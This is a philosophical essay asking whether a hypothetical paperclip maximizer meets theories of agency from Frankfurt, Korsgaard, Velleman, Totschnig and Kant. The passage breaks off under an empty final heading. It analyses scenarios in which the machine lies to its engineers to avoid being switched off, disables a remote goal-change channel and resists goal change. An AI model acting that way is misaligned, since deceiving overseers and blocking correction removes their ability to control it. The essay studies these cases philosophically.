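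By the letter of Frankfurt's definition, the maximizer isn't a wanton, even if it cares about its will only as a means to paperclips. One could object that Frankfurt describes a rational wanton as someone unconcerned with "the desirability of his desires themselves". But he adds in a footnote that second-order volitions evaluate desires only in the sense that they are preferences. He says people may form them capriciously, and that there is no essential restriction on their basis. If a whim is a sufficient basis, it is hard to see why a forecast of paperclip production isn't. The maximizer therefore meets the standard, but so easily that one may question the standard's purpose.

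### Judging the goal by the goal

It is easy because the machine uses its goal to judge its goal, as in Häggström's calculation. Write V(G, H) for the amount of whatever goal G aims at that the machine expects if it has goal H. Then G passes if

V(G, G) ≥ V(G, H)

for every goal H that the machine could have instead. Paperclips normally pass. Now take a staple maximizer with equivalent factories. It expects 10²⁰ staples if it keeps its goal and almost none if it starts wanting paperclips, so staples pass too. A machine whose only goal is to cause as much suffering as possible will also approve of its goal, because it would cause less suffering if it wanted something else. Each of these machines would endorse itself and oppose the other two, without making any mistake in the arithmetic. So this kind of reflection hardly helps us choose between goals.

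Korsgaard finds a similar test in Hume. On this view, a faculty's verdicts have a genuine claim on us if the faculty yields a positive verdict when we apply it to itself. Hume thought the understanding fails this test, because the more we reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident we become that it does. He thought the moral sense passes, because when we discover that our moral feelings come from sympathy, we approve of sympathy.

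Korsgaard suspects that Hume got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who considered an objection. We approve of a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice, but this seems trivial if we are using the benevolent sense to judge. Someone with a malicious moral sense could presumably approve of it just as much. Hutcheson answered that we can also judge the moral sense from other points of view, such as self-interest, though nobody can step outside all of them and still ask what is good. This gives the test some force for people, because self-interest might have conflicted with morality, and Hume thought it important that it didn't. The maximizer has only one point of view, so it has no other from which to judge its goal.

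Some goals fail even by their own standard, because pursuing them is self-defeating. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake. A machine that wanted only its own contentment might get 40 units of it by aiming at contentment but 60 by caring about boats. It would then prefer to care about boats. The extreme case is a machine whose only final goal is that no machine should have a final goal. It would presumably remove every other machine's final goals first, and then its own.

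The goal of maximizing paperclips isn't self-defeating in itself, but circumstances can make it so. In Häggström's kidnapper case, there would be more paperclips if the maximizer had a different goal. By stipulation its goal can't change, so it would keep a goal it had reason to drop. Even then, it would want to drop the goal for the sake of paperclips. The test measures whether having a goal is a good way to achieve it, but doesn't assess whether the goal is worth achieving.

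### Setting the goal aside

People can also question the goal itself. A woman who has spent twenty years trying to win tennis tournaments may wonder whether winning them is worth devoting her life to, and she won't judge that by how many she has won.

Korsgaard thinks this is possible because self-consciousness gives a person some distance from her desires, so she has to decide whether a desire is a reason to act. Korsgaard says the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success", meaning that a motive becomes a reason if it survives this scrutiny.

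But the scrutiny has to stop somewhere. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a nephew who will waste it on beer and comic books. She disapproves of suppressing the will, but she has read Hume and believes she disapproves only because such acts usually do harm, which this one won't. So she sets her disapproval aside and prepares to do whatever is most useful. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there. If her disapproval needed a justification, so does her inclination to be useful, and so will whatever she appeals to next.

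For the maximizer, the regress starts immediately, with the dilemma that Petersen named after Hume. If a standard could turn the machine away from paperclips, it would be a further final goal, and the machine wouldn't be a paperclip maximizer. Otherwise, the standard would make no difference to the machine's choices. A designer couldn't avoid the regress by installing a higher goal, such as benefiting sentient creatures, because one could then ask the machine to justify that goal.

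People face the same difficulty, but they have many concerns and can judge each by the others. Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that we can dissociate ourselves from some of our ends only from the standpoint of others that we still hold. Someone who disowned all of them would have no standpoint left. The tennis player can question her pursuit of trophies because she also loves her children, or is bored, but the maximizer has no other final goal from which to question making paperclips.

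Frankfurt thinks that a decisive commitment can end the regress of higher-order desires. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and he needn't ask whether he wants to want it. Watson objects that this is arbitrary if it means only that the man refuses to go any higher. Either view would help the case for the maximizer's agency. If decisiveness is enough, the maximizer meets the condition, because it has never had a reservation about paperclips.

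### A standard without a goal

Korsgaard takes her own answer from Kant. She argues that the will can't choose for no reason, so it must act on some law or principle. If it is free, nothing outside it can impose that law. But until it has a law it has no reasons, so it has no reason to adopt one law over another. Her solution is that the only requirement is to have a law. She understands Kant's categorical imperative this way, as the requirement that we act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we could make a law for ourselves. This requirement doesn't add another goal that would itself need to be justified.

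For Korsgaard, a maxim's goodness lies in how its act and purpose fit together. She borrows an example from Plato. "I will keep my weapon, because I want it for myself" is a good maxim. Refusing to return your weapon because I want it is a bad one, although the purpose is the same. Refusing to return it because you have gone mad and may hurt someone is good, although the act is the same as in the bad maxim.

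Suppose the maximizer's maxim is to melt down a car because the steel will make a million clips. It can follow this as a law of its own conduct, melting any car whenever that yields more clips than the alternatives, and it will never want to make an exception. Whether *everyone* could follow such a law is a further question, which requires an argument Korsgaard hasn't yet given.

What someone can will as a law depends on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, the description under which they value themselves and find their actions worth undertaking. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist. Someone who sees herself as the steward of her own interests will have the law of an egoist. Korsgaard concedes that so far her argument is "formal, and in one sense empty". She even supplies a law for the person who acts on every passing desire. Such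 a person can't be a true wanton, because a reflective being who acts that way must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and this commits her to a principle. By the same reasoning, a reflective maximizer would be committed to the principle that more paperclips are a reason to act.

Korsgaard then tries to show that some identity is unavoidable. She argues that we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. Since human beings can't act without a conception of themselves that gives them reasons, they must value the humanity that creates this need. The maximizer seems able to resist this argument. Its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on their being important to it. It gives full weight to clips in a world where it no longer exists, and it would scrap itself for one more clip. Korsgaard would ask what makes those clips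 good, if neither the clips nor the machine is the source of their goodness. But the machine can act without thinking that they are good. It needs only a ranking of outcomes and a forecast, whereas her argument is about beings who must endorse their impulses before acting on them.

This may be why a Kantian would say the maximizer has no law at all. Korsgaard compares having a reason to being a citizen under a law. The citizen must be able to disobey, or the relation is merely causal. She objects to Hume that if your reason is your strongest desire and you always act on it, you can never be wrong. The maximizer can be wrong about how many clips a plan will produce, but it can't calculate that a plan is best and then fail to carry it out. It would never have grounds for guilt or remorse, which Korsgaard sees as how we punish ourselves for ignoring our own conclusions.

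Yet an inability to disobey one's own judgment doesn't always look like a defect. Watson distinguishes an agent's valuational system, which yields judgments about what to do, from its motivational system, which moves it to act. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal can conflict with his judgment about what to do. No such conflict is possible in God, as traditionally conceived, and Watson says that God is the only free agent without qualification. If perfect obedience to his own judgment doesn't count against God, it can't by itself count against the maximizer.

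Watson says that brutes also have a single source of motivation, but theirs is appetite. So the dispute is about whether the maximizer's utility function is more like a judgment or an appetite. Combined with the maximizer's probabilities, the function yields a verdict on what to do, which fits part of Watson's description of values. But he also says that values rank states of affairs by their worth, and the maximizer's specification doesn't establish that it regards a world with more clips as worth more.

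*Responsibility for Self* (Taylor, 1976) distinguishes between weak and strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, desiring something is enough to make it good, and we turn it down only because it conflicts with something we want more. In strong evaluation, we judge some desires to be base or unworthy. Someone may refuse to do a cowardly thing even though refusing gains him nothing else he wants. The maximizer evaluates only in the weak sense. It will reject a way of making paperclips if another way makes more, but never because it judges the first unworthy. If agency requires strong evaluation, the maximizer is not an agent.

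### Caligula and the coherent eccentrics

Philosophers debated human versions of this problem before they discussed paperclip maximizers. The most famous is the ideally coherent Caligula in Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, which discusses Korsgaard's lectures. This Caligula wants other people to suffer. He isn't confused about the facts, and his aims don't conflict. If he reflects on his cruelty in light of everything else he cares about, he finds no objection to it. So a monstrous motive can apparently survive reflection.

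Street (2009), in *In defense of future Tuesday indifference*, calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist about reasons: she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from that agent's own evaluative standpoint. Korsgaard believes that every such standpoint leads to morality if one thinks it through, but Street thinks where it leads depends on the values the agent starts with, which are contingent. On her view, Caligula therefore has reason to torture people, and a maximizer that valued only paperclips would have reason to turn us into them. Nobody is obliged to let them do so, and people who value human life have reason to stop both and don't need to persuade them first.

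Many philosophers find it incredible that Caligula has any reason to torture people. Street describes her eccentrics in vivid detail to make them look less irrational and more like members of another species. One is a calm man who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, rejects her choice of interpretations and urges another. A critic could, for instance, imagine a man who finds Tuesday pain as dreadful as any other pain, yet still approves of his decision to schedule it even while he screams. If he still seems irrational, his endorsement hasn't made his decision rational.

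A more radical reply is that nobody can conceive of these people in full detail. If Caligula enjoys his dinner and minds having toothache, as ordinary people do, he wants other things besides suffering, and some of those wants might give him reason not to be cruel. If he has no ordinary appetites, it is hard to say what his mind would be like. He may seem imaginable only because his description is one sentence long. In a 1995 interview, Parfit himself called indifference to future Tuesdays "purely imaginary" and compared it with our familiar habit of caring less about pains that are further in the future. A brief description is enough for that comparison, but it doesn't establish that a whole mind could work this way.

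The reply has less force against the paperclip maximizer. The machine has no bodily needs or childhood that its goal must fit with, and we can work out from its specification how it would choose in any situation, at least if its utility has an upper limit. But we can't easily say what it would be for such a machine to *value* paperclips, as opposed to ranking outcomes by them, and Street's conclusion is about agents who value things. If ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking is enough for valuing, the maximizer is the easiest of her eccentrics to conceive. Otherwise, her theory doesn't yet imply that the machine has any reasons, even to make paperclips.

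### What approval would add

Suppose an engineer decides that the maximizer's endorsement of its goal isn't genuine, so she installs a module that produces a feeling of approval whenever the machine considers that goal. If the feeling has no effect on its choices, the machine builds the same factories and melts the same cars as before.

She could make the glow matter by adding it to the utility function, so that an outcome scores one point per clip and another 1,000 if the machine approves of its goal. But the machine would then give up 999 clips to keep approving, so it would no longer be a paperclip maximizer. She could instead say that the machine approves of its goal if it prefers having that goal, judging by the number of clips that result. By that definition, it normally approved of its goal before she changed anything.

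Watson has a similar complaint about Frankfurt's hierarchy. Second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about those too, and not care which of them won. Watson thinks that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that their approval of their desires follows from the answer. If he is right, the machine would need to be able to judge that something was worth doing, and the positive feeling the engineer gave it toward its existing goal doesn't provide that ability.

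Approval might still affect whether we should blame the machine, since Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. But blame also depends on other capacities. Strawson (1962) says in *Freedom and Resentment* that we tend to stop resenting someone we see as wholly lacking a moral sense, and start treating him as a problem of management and control. The module wouldn't give the maximizer a moral sense. Its victims could still appeal to it only by offering paperclips, so they would have the same grounds as before for trying to contain it instead of reproaching it.

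## Self-understanding

An agent can understand why it does something without approving of it. Velleman's theory of action depends on understanding rather than approval. In his view, to act is to do what makes sense to oneself, given one's motives and character. He also requires agents to aim at understanding themselves, and it is doubtful that the paperclip maximizer does, even if it has a single goal and an accurate model of itself.

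### From crying to having a cry

Velleman (2014), in *Symposium on How We Get Along*, starts with someone who is crying uncontrollably and then settles down to have a good cry. At first her grief simply produces tears. Then she realizes what she is crying about, and crying seems to her the sensible thing to do. If she hadn't been able to think of a cause, she would have wondered why she was crying, and her tears would have tapered off. Instead she carries on, partly because crying makes sense to her. Velleman thinks this extra influence turns her crying from mere behaviour into an action.

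Velleman attributes the influence to a drive toward self-understanding, which he thinks accounts for four features of action: agents know what they are doing, choose between alternatives, commit themselves in advance, and act for reasons. The woman cries mainly because of her grief, which the drive can only reinforce or oppose. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, quotes a comparison with efficiency from Velleman's book *How We Get Along*. Nobody can pursue efficiency alone. We try to pursue other things efficiently, but we still want those things for themselves.

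An action "makes sense" here if the agent can explain it by her motives, habits and other traits, even if it isn't wise or good. A reason for an action is whatever indicates that the action would be intelligible in this way. Velleman argues that every action aims at intelligibility, so intelligibility is a standard for action as such, just as truth is for belief. Agents should do what they have some motive to do, and only if it makes sense. They needn't do as many intelligible things as they can, just as believers needn't collect truths.

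In the lecture *Morality Here and There*, Velleman gives an example of behaviour that has a motive but isn't an action. He was once introduced to a man and said "Pleased to meet me." He realized afterwards that he had wanted to tell the man how to feel about the introduction. But he was surprised to hear the words, and felt that it hadn't been him speaking.

The theory fits some actions better than others. Hazlett (2009), reviewing *How We Get Along*, describes biting into a bagel because he is hungry. Eating it makes sense, but he isn't trying to do something that makes sense. Velleman answers a similar worry from the philosopher Tamar Schapiro by saying that the drive works mostly without our noticing. He cites experiments in which psychologists induced people to say things they then came to believe, or to attribute to themselves emotions they then displayed. This is evidence that human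 beings like their behaviour and their picture of themselves to match, but it can't show that nothing could act without such a drive.

### One explanation for everything

People often misunderstand themselves, and Velleman explains weakness of will as one result. Suppose a man who thinks he is brave sets out to confront his boss and finds that he can't go through with it. He was trying to act out a trait he doesn't have. Thinking of himself as brave may have made him brave before by steadying his nerves, but he failed to notice that it wouldn't this time.

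The paperclip maximizer never has trouble explaining its decisions. Suppose it builds a hospital for the workers at its steel mill. Its complete explanation is that it wants clips and expects healthier workers to produce 30,000 more of them than the building materials would have made. If it closes the hospital five years later, when robots have replaced the workers, it can explain that decision in the same way.

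The same goal explains why the maximizer built the hospital and why it closed it. This explanation is informative because the goal, combined with what the machine believed at the time, rules out nearly everything else it could have done. If someone had told the machine when the robots would arrive, it could have predicted when it would close the hospital. Few people could predict their own careers that well. Its explanations don't mention emotions or habits, as ours do, because it has none. So if the standard is how well an agent understands what it does, the maximizer does better than any human being.

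### Whether the maximizer has the aim

Velleman requires more than an accurate self-model. He says that a person is acting only if his movements are aimed at intelligibility as well as at his other goals. The maximizer has an accurate model of itself, but it values that model only as a means to paperclips, because they are its only final goal.

A paperclip maximizer with Velleman's drive, which makes it prefer actions it can make sense of, would nearly always act the same as one without it, so the difference is hard to detect in behaviour. If its only other goal is paperclips, the action that makes most sense to it is the one with the highest expected paperclip utility.

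The maximizer and the second machine might respond differently to a movement they can't explain. Suppose a loose wire makes one of the maximizer's cranes swing back and forth. The swinging wastes enough electricity to make two clips, but finding the cause would use enough resources to make five, so the maximizer lets the crane swing. The second machine would be inclined to stop the crane just because the movement made no sense, as the weeping woman would have stopped weeping if she hadn't known why she was doing it. But the maximizer's decision to leave the crane alone is intelligible, so the example shows only that it investigates itself when doing so yields more clips, not that it understands its decisions any less well.

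By Velleman's definition, the maximizer probably isn't an agent. It isn't a defective agent either, because his standard applies only to things with a drive toward self-understanding. But the machine seems to have the four features that the drive was supposed to explain: it knows what it is doing, compares alternatives, makes plans that it later carries out, and is moved to act by considerations, as when a forecast of healthier workers leads it to build a hospital. If all this is possible without the drive, then the drive isn't what makes action possible.

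Velleman could deny that the machine really acts for reasons. In *Morality Here and There*, he says that considerations must cause behaviour *because* they are reasons for it. In his theory, the forecast is a reason because it would make building the hospital intelligible. The forecast also predicts more clips, and only that prediction affects what the maximizer does. This reply is consistent, but it makes agency depend on a difference in mechanism that would hardly ever affect what the machine did. Someone who didn't already accept the theory would want to know why that difference matters so much.

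Clark raises the related objection that Velleman's account of action doesn't establish that all agents share one aim. Anyone who searches for her keys wants to find her keys, but it doesn't follow that everyone who searches for things has a general desire to find things. Similarly, someone making shrimp Alfredo may be trying to cook it in a way that makes sense, while sighing without considering whether the sighs make sense. Velleman replies that a person deciding between several actions can't be guided by an aim that belongs to only one of them, so she must already want to do whichever makes the most sense.

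That is a good reply for people, who have many motives and need a way to choose between them. But the maximizer already has an aim that covers every choice, so it doesn't need a further one. Clark suggests that Velleman might instead argue that human beings can't help wanting to understand themselves. Velleman believes this, but a standard based on human nature wouldn't apply to the machine.

In *Morality Here and There*, Velleman puts the requirement differently. He describes the Sherpa, who according to ethnographers rarely explain what people do by their motives and instead talk about social roles and situations. They are plainly agents, so he concludes that agency requires a commitment to being an agent under some picture of what an agent is, but not any particular picture. A waiter committed to his role makes his behaviour his own in this way.

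The maximizer has a picture of itself, but it doesn't care whether it is the one making the clips. It values being an agent only because this produces clips. Velleman asks what sort of autonomy it would be if you were "stuck with it anyway, without being committed to it". The maximizer seems to be in roughly that position, since it would follow its principle of choice whether or not it cared about being something that follows that principle.

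### An agent that needs no one

Even if the maximizer did aim at self-understanding, that wouldn't make it moral, and Velleman doesn't claim that it would. According to the publisher's summary of *How We Get Along* (2009), he finds rational grounds for morality, "though not a rational guarantee". He calls practical reasoning "pro-moral", meaning that it favours morality without requiring moral action.

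Velleman connects self-understanding to morality through our interactions with other people. He compares us to improvising actors, each playing himself, who can respond sensibly to one another only if they understand one another's lines. In the chapter *Theory*, he says that people therefore tend to converge on ways of acting that everyone recognizes. Buying bread, for example, is easy because the baker and the customer both know how the exchange works. Hazlett reports that, on Velleman's view, this creates rational pressure toward ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality". In the long run, such ways of life begin to look like moralities.

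The pressure doesn't always lead people to change for the better. Hazlett notes that the theory never requires people to change in ways that would make no sense given how they see themselves. A committed racist, for example, may find no intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as the people she despises. Velleman allows people to experiment with new ways of life, though they may have to pretend at first, but the theory still favours staying as one is.

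While the maximizer depends on people, it has good reason to be intelligible to them. It must buy steel, sign contracts and pay its bills, and a supplier who couldn't understand its orders would be no use to it. It would learn the customs of business and follow them scrupulously for as long as doing so served its goal. But it wants suppliers to understand it so that it can get steel. It doesn't need their help to understand itself, because its model of itself includes the goal and the calculations behind every choice.

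Once a paperclip maximizer has its own mines and robots, it no longer needs anyone to understand it. A Sherpa case that Velleman discusses shows how much his argument depends on people having to live together. A man accused a Sherpa of murdering his older brother. The court had both men flogged and, when neither changed his story, settled the matter by throwing dice. Ethnographers report that the aim in such disputes is to agree on a story that lets neighbours keep living side by side, even if the story is false. A maximizer that can remove its neighbours doesn't need such an agreement.

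Mutual understanding would not be enough to make the parties treat each other well. The maximizer may be very easy to understand, since everyone knows exactly what it wants, but two opposing generals can also understand each other perfectly and still fight. For mutual understanding to lead toward morality, the parties must also have reasons to keep dealing with one another, such as affection or dependence. Humans commonly have such reasons, which is probably why Velleman's claim is plausible for us, but the self-sufficient maximizer has none.

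### Totschnig on changing a final goal

Understanding the world better might still change the machine's goal, even if no one else is around. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that this could happen to any AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, even if its goal is fixed. Totschnig is interested in Kant's stronger sense, in which an autonomous agent decides its own goal. He opposes what he calls the finality argument. Its premise is that a rational agent must have a well-defined final goal, since without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. The rest is the familiar case for goal preservation, that the agent judges any change of goal by its current goal and so never makes one.

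That conclusion has exceptions, such as Häggström's kidnapper, but Totschnig objects instead to an assumption he sees in the argument, that an agent's ultimate goals are entirely separate from its beliefs about the world. He argues that a goal depends on those beliefs for its meaning and validity.

Totschnig's argument about meaning extends Petersen's point that "paperclip" is vague. Petersen allowed that a designer might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size. Totschnig denies this, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. If someone gave us a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, we could read the goal as they did and conclude that nobody can achieve it, or we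 could work out what they would have wanted had they known what we know.

This is a real difficulty for anyone trying to build a paperclip maximizer, and it casts some doubt on the stipulation that the machine's utility function settles every case. But new physics would at most change the machine's account of what a paperclip is, without making it care about anything else. Totschnig says that, for all practical purposes, interpreting a goal in this way counts as choosing it. That seems too generous. A soldier who has to work out what an ambiguous order means has some freedom, but he is still following the order.

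Totschnig puts more weight on validity, and considers this part of his argument incontrovertible. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some higher value or principle, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized. Those values might come from the objective world, from reason, from the agent's evolution or from its own will, and Totschnig says we should expect the AI to change its original goal in each case. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip AI, but can't hope to keep an advanced AI under our control.

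The weak point is the claim that every goal needs a higher value behind it. This is true of instrumental goals. If it were true of final goals too, the regress that Korsgaard's lawyer faced would start again with the higher value. If some values need no basis, Totschnig has to explain why making paperclips can't be one of them. His last possibility makes the problem obvious. If values come from an agent's own will, a machine that wills only paperclips has already found its value, and it is hard to see why it would change. (Whether a full understanding of the world would include moral truths is a question for moral realists.)

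The maximizer could also accept Totschnig's account of goals and keep making paperclips, as it did after writing its essay against them. To rule this out, Totschnig would need an argument that recognizing a goal as baseless removes the motive to pursue it.

Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article, suspects that writers in this debate all project some human self-image onto future AI and disagree only about which self-image is right. This seems a fair criticism of Totschnig, who infers that a machine with our general abilities would share our sense that goals need justifying.

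### Dennis's commentary

In a reply in the same journal, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may well change their goals, but for different reasons. No agent can have a perfect model of the world, because such a model would have to be as complex as the world itself. So even an agent that always tries to maximize its utility might take an action that unexpectedly changes its utility function. Real systems also have limited time and memory, and may settle for an action that is good enough. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that a system either has or hasn't brought about, so a machine could aim to make enough paperclips and then stop.

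These points count against the claim that no AI will ever change its goal, but they don't support Totschnig's picture of an agent that revises its goal because it understands more. If a hay fever pill gives a person a passion for gambling, she has changed, but not because she understood more. A machine whose goal is to make only enough clips can stop without revising its final goal, because it has achieved it.

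Dennis is more persuasive about autonomy. She imagines a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity. It adopts lower goals as they become useful, so it makes paperclips until there are enough and then makes something else. Totschnig would presumably deny that it is fully autonomous, since its highest goal never changes. But most people who watched it would call it autonomous, and Dennis sees no good reason to say that an agent whose highest goal is fixed can't be autonomous. She also notes that Totschnig doesn't say clearly whether an agent must acquire its values for itself. If it doesn't have to, designers might be able to give a machine good values without making it any less autonomous.

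Totschnig could answer that the servant of humanity is flexible only about means. That is true, but a person can love justice all her life, changing careers whenever she finds a better way to serve it, without seeming to lack autonomy. If her constancy is compatible with autonomy, a fixed goal can't be enough to disqualify the maximizer. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a machine so intelligent and so rigid, but she doesn't take this as proof that one couldn't exist.

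### A goal from the order book

Totschnig expects an advanced AI to understand its own history. Suppose the maximizer finds the original order in its manufacturer's archive and learns that an engineer specified paperclips because the company sold them. If the company had sold staples, the machine would now want staples. Knowing this might seem like a reason for it to be less attached to paperclips.

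Learning where a belief came from often does matter. Suppose a man believes there is a spare key under the mat, then learns that he believes it only because a hypnotist picked the sentence out of a hat. He should stop relying on the belief, because it is supposed to be true and he acquired it in a way that had nothing to do with where the key was. If the maximizer believed that paperclips were the most valuable things in the universe, learning about the company's order would undermine that belief too, because the company chose paperclips to make money. But the machine can want paperclips without believing this. Its goal isn't meant to represent anything, so the discovery gives it nothing to correct.

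Discovering that its goal came from an order form would improve the maximizer's self-understanding. In Velleman's theory, an agent understands its behaviour by tracing it to its motives, and the maximizer could now explain where its motive came from. It may also learn something useful, for example that the company kept a way to change the goal remotely. That would give it a reason to disable the remote access but not to give up paperclips.

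Suppose a woman learns that evolution shaped her values. She loves her children, craves sugar and distrusts strangers, and she accepts that each feeling helped her ancestors leave descendants. She will probably go on loving her children just as much. She may resist the craving, but mainly because she already wanted to stay healthy. The distrust is the most likely to fade, because it rests on a belief that strangers are dangerous. Once she sees that evolution could have given her this belief even if the people she meets are harmless, she has reason to check it.

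So whether the woman should keep a value depends on what else she cares about and on whether the value rests on a doubtful belief. An outside origin isn't enough reason to give a value up. If it were, she would have to give up all her values, including whichever one led her to object to such origins. The maximizer has no other final goals, and its desire for paperclips doesn't rest on a belief that they are worth having, so neither consideration applies to it.

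One important difference between the cases is that the manufacturer had plans for the machine, while evolution had none for the woman. People often mind this difference. Someone who discovered that her parents had raised her to love accountancy so that she would do their books might feel used, and might start to doubt that the love was really her own. Wheeler's *Autonomy* discusses an account by the philosopher Margaret Boden that helps to explain this reaction. Boden holds that an agent is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from mechanisms that its own experience has shaped, that it generated itself, and that it can reflect on and modify. By this standard, the maximizer may be fairly autonomous in the skills it has taught itself, but an engineer gave it its final goal, which never changes.

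So the maximizer may be less autonomous than the accountant. But she has a reason to reconsider her career because she cares about living her own life, and the maximizer doesn't care about that. Suppose that self-copying factories had competed on another planet for a million years, and that a machine with exactly the same goal as the maximizer had emerged without a designer. By Boden's measure, that machine's goal might be more its own than the maximizer's is. But if the maximizer ought to give up its goal, it is hard to see why the other machine shouldn't do the same.

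## Universalizability

Coherence, endorsement and self-understanding all concern an agent's relation to itself. Universalizability also involves other agents, because it requires that an agent be able to will its principle of action as a principle for everyone. Kant made this the supreme principle of morality, and Korsgaard tries to derive it from the nature of action. The paperclip maximizer does better on this requirement than many people would, even though it would melt down a city for its metal, because it makes no exception for itself.

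### Kant's two tests

A maxim includes both an act and its purpose. Kant's formula of universal law is that you should act only on a maxim that you could also will everyone to follow. *Agency and Responsibility* explains that this involves two tests. The maxim must be capable of being a universal law, and you must also be able to will that it become one.

A maxim that can't be a universal law involves what Kantians call a contradiction in conception. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow by making one. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, notes that Korsgaard treats this as a practical contradiction, meaning that the maxim fails because the man couldn't achieve his purpose by acting on it if everyone else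 did too.

A maxim can pass this test and still involve a contradiction in the will. Kant imagines someone who ignores people in need. The human race could survive even if everyone behaved like that, so there is no contradiction in conception. But Kant thinks nobody can will such a world, because anyone might need help one day and would want it.

### Everyone makes paperclips

Suppose the maximizer's maxim is "I will turn available matter into paperclips." If everyone acted on it, eight billion people would be helping the machine make paperclips. This would serve its purpose, which is to increase the number of paperclips, better than acting alone.

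If a contradiction in conception is a practical one, this law doesn't produce one, because the maximizer could still achieve its purpose if everyone followed the law. One might object that available matter includes people, so everyone who followed the law would eventually become paperclips, and nobody would be left to follow it. But few people conclude that monks act wrongly, even though universal celibacy would also leave nobody to be celibate.

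There is also no contradiction in the will. The maximizer may need help, but in this world everyone is helping. It might worry that they would help badly, for example by melting down a factory to make 10,000 clips today when the factory could have made ten million next year. So it would prefer a more careful law, "Do whatever will result in the most paperclips." The maximizer could will this law without reservation, even if another agent then melted it down, provided that this produced more clips than leaving it alone.

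Cummiskey makes a similar point about consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He asks how universalizing a consequentialist principle could produce a practical contradiction, since the good would increase if everyone followed it. The same reasoning applies to maximizing paperclips. However, he thinks passing this test isn't enough to make a maximizing principle a moral requirement. Its end must also be one that practical reason makes necessary, as Kant thought the happiness of others was. Paperclips are hardly a necessary end, so Kant's formula at most permits an agent to maximize them.

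Suppose the machine acts on a more specific maxim, "I will lie about my aims when that will result in more paperclips," and hides its plans because its engineers would otherwise switch it off. This resembles the false promise, since nobody would believe anyone's account of their aims if everyone lied about them. The maxim therefore fails if its purpose is to win the engineers' trust. But it passes if its purpose is to make paperclips, because if everyone acted on it, everyone would be trying to increase the number of paperclips. The engineers would then have no wish to switch the machine off, and it would have no need to lie to them.

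### A rival that wants staples

If everyone acted on the maxim "I will use anything, including other agents, for my final goal, whatever it is," they would treat one another as raw material. Such a world is grim but conceivable, so the question is whether the maximizer could will that world.

Suppose the only other agent is a staple maximizer. A staple takes as much steel as a paperclip, and there is enough steel for 10²⁰ of either. If the machines are equally strong, each controls half of it. If both act on the maxim, they will fight. Suppose they destroy 60% of the steel before reaching a stalemate, leaving each with half of what remains. The paperclip maximizer then makes 2 × 10¹⁹ clips. If both leave the other's steel alone, it makes 5 × 10¹⁹. It therefore has good reason not to will the maxim as a universal law.

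If the paperclip maximizer is far stronger, it may control 99% of the steel from the start. Suppose it can win a war that destroys only 0.5% of the total, and then take everything left. The table also shows how many clips it would make if the positions were reversed.

| | Both use everything they can | Both leave each other's steel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Paperclip maximizer far stronger | 9.95 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ |
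| Paperclip maximizer far weaker | 0 | 10¹⁸ |

Only the stronger machine can will the maxim, because it would win the resulting war. If each machine may consider its own strength, a maxim can be permissible for the powerful and forbidden to everyone else.

Facts about power are hard to exclude altogether. Kant's argument for helping people depends on our vulnerability, and a billionaire with private doctors might calculate that he will never need a stranger's help. But a universal law is supposed to apply to all agents, whatever their power, so a Kantian could require the machine to choose a law without knowing whether it is strong or weak.

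Suppose the machine knows that it wants paperclips, but thinks it equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party. If it values clips linearly, war is worth an expected 4.975 × 10¹⁹ clips and restraint 5 × 10¹⁹. It rejects the maxim, but only because war wastes steel, and it would be indifferent if fighting destroyed nothing. A machine with the utility ceiling used earlier rejects the maxim much more firmly. Restraint gives it almost the maximum utility of 1 in either position, whereas war gives it an even chance of almost 1 or 0.

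But the actual machine knows how strong it is, and it can use that knowledge without inconsistency. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs what she calls the moral law, which requires maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. The categorical imperative isn't enough, because on her reading it requires only a law of some kind. The maxim breaks the moral law whatever the balance of power, because the weaker staple machine couldn't cooperate on the terms the stronger one prefers. However, Korsgaard agrees that the moral law doesn't follow from the categorical imperative without a further argument.

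The paperclip maximizer would probably keep a truce with an equal rival, but only because the truce produced more clips. Discovering that a maxim had failed Kant's test wouldn't motivate it to act differently. Kant had a similar worry about people. According to Korsgaard's *How We Can Be Free* (2025), he wondered how pure practical reason could motivate us, but saw no such puzzle about taking the means to our ends, because he thought desire supplies the motive there. Korsgaard argues that this contrast is mistaken. If she is right, the maximizer's defenders can't assume that universal law needs an explanation and means-end reasoning doesn't. But the machine's specification includes means-end reasoning and no motive to follow universal law.

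### Which maxim the machine acts on

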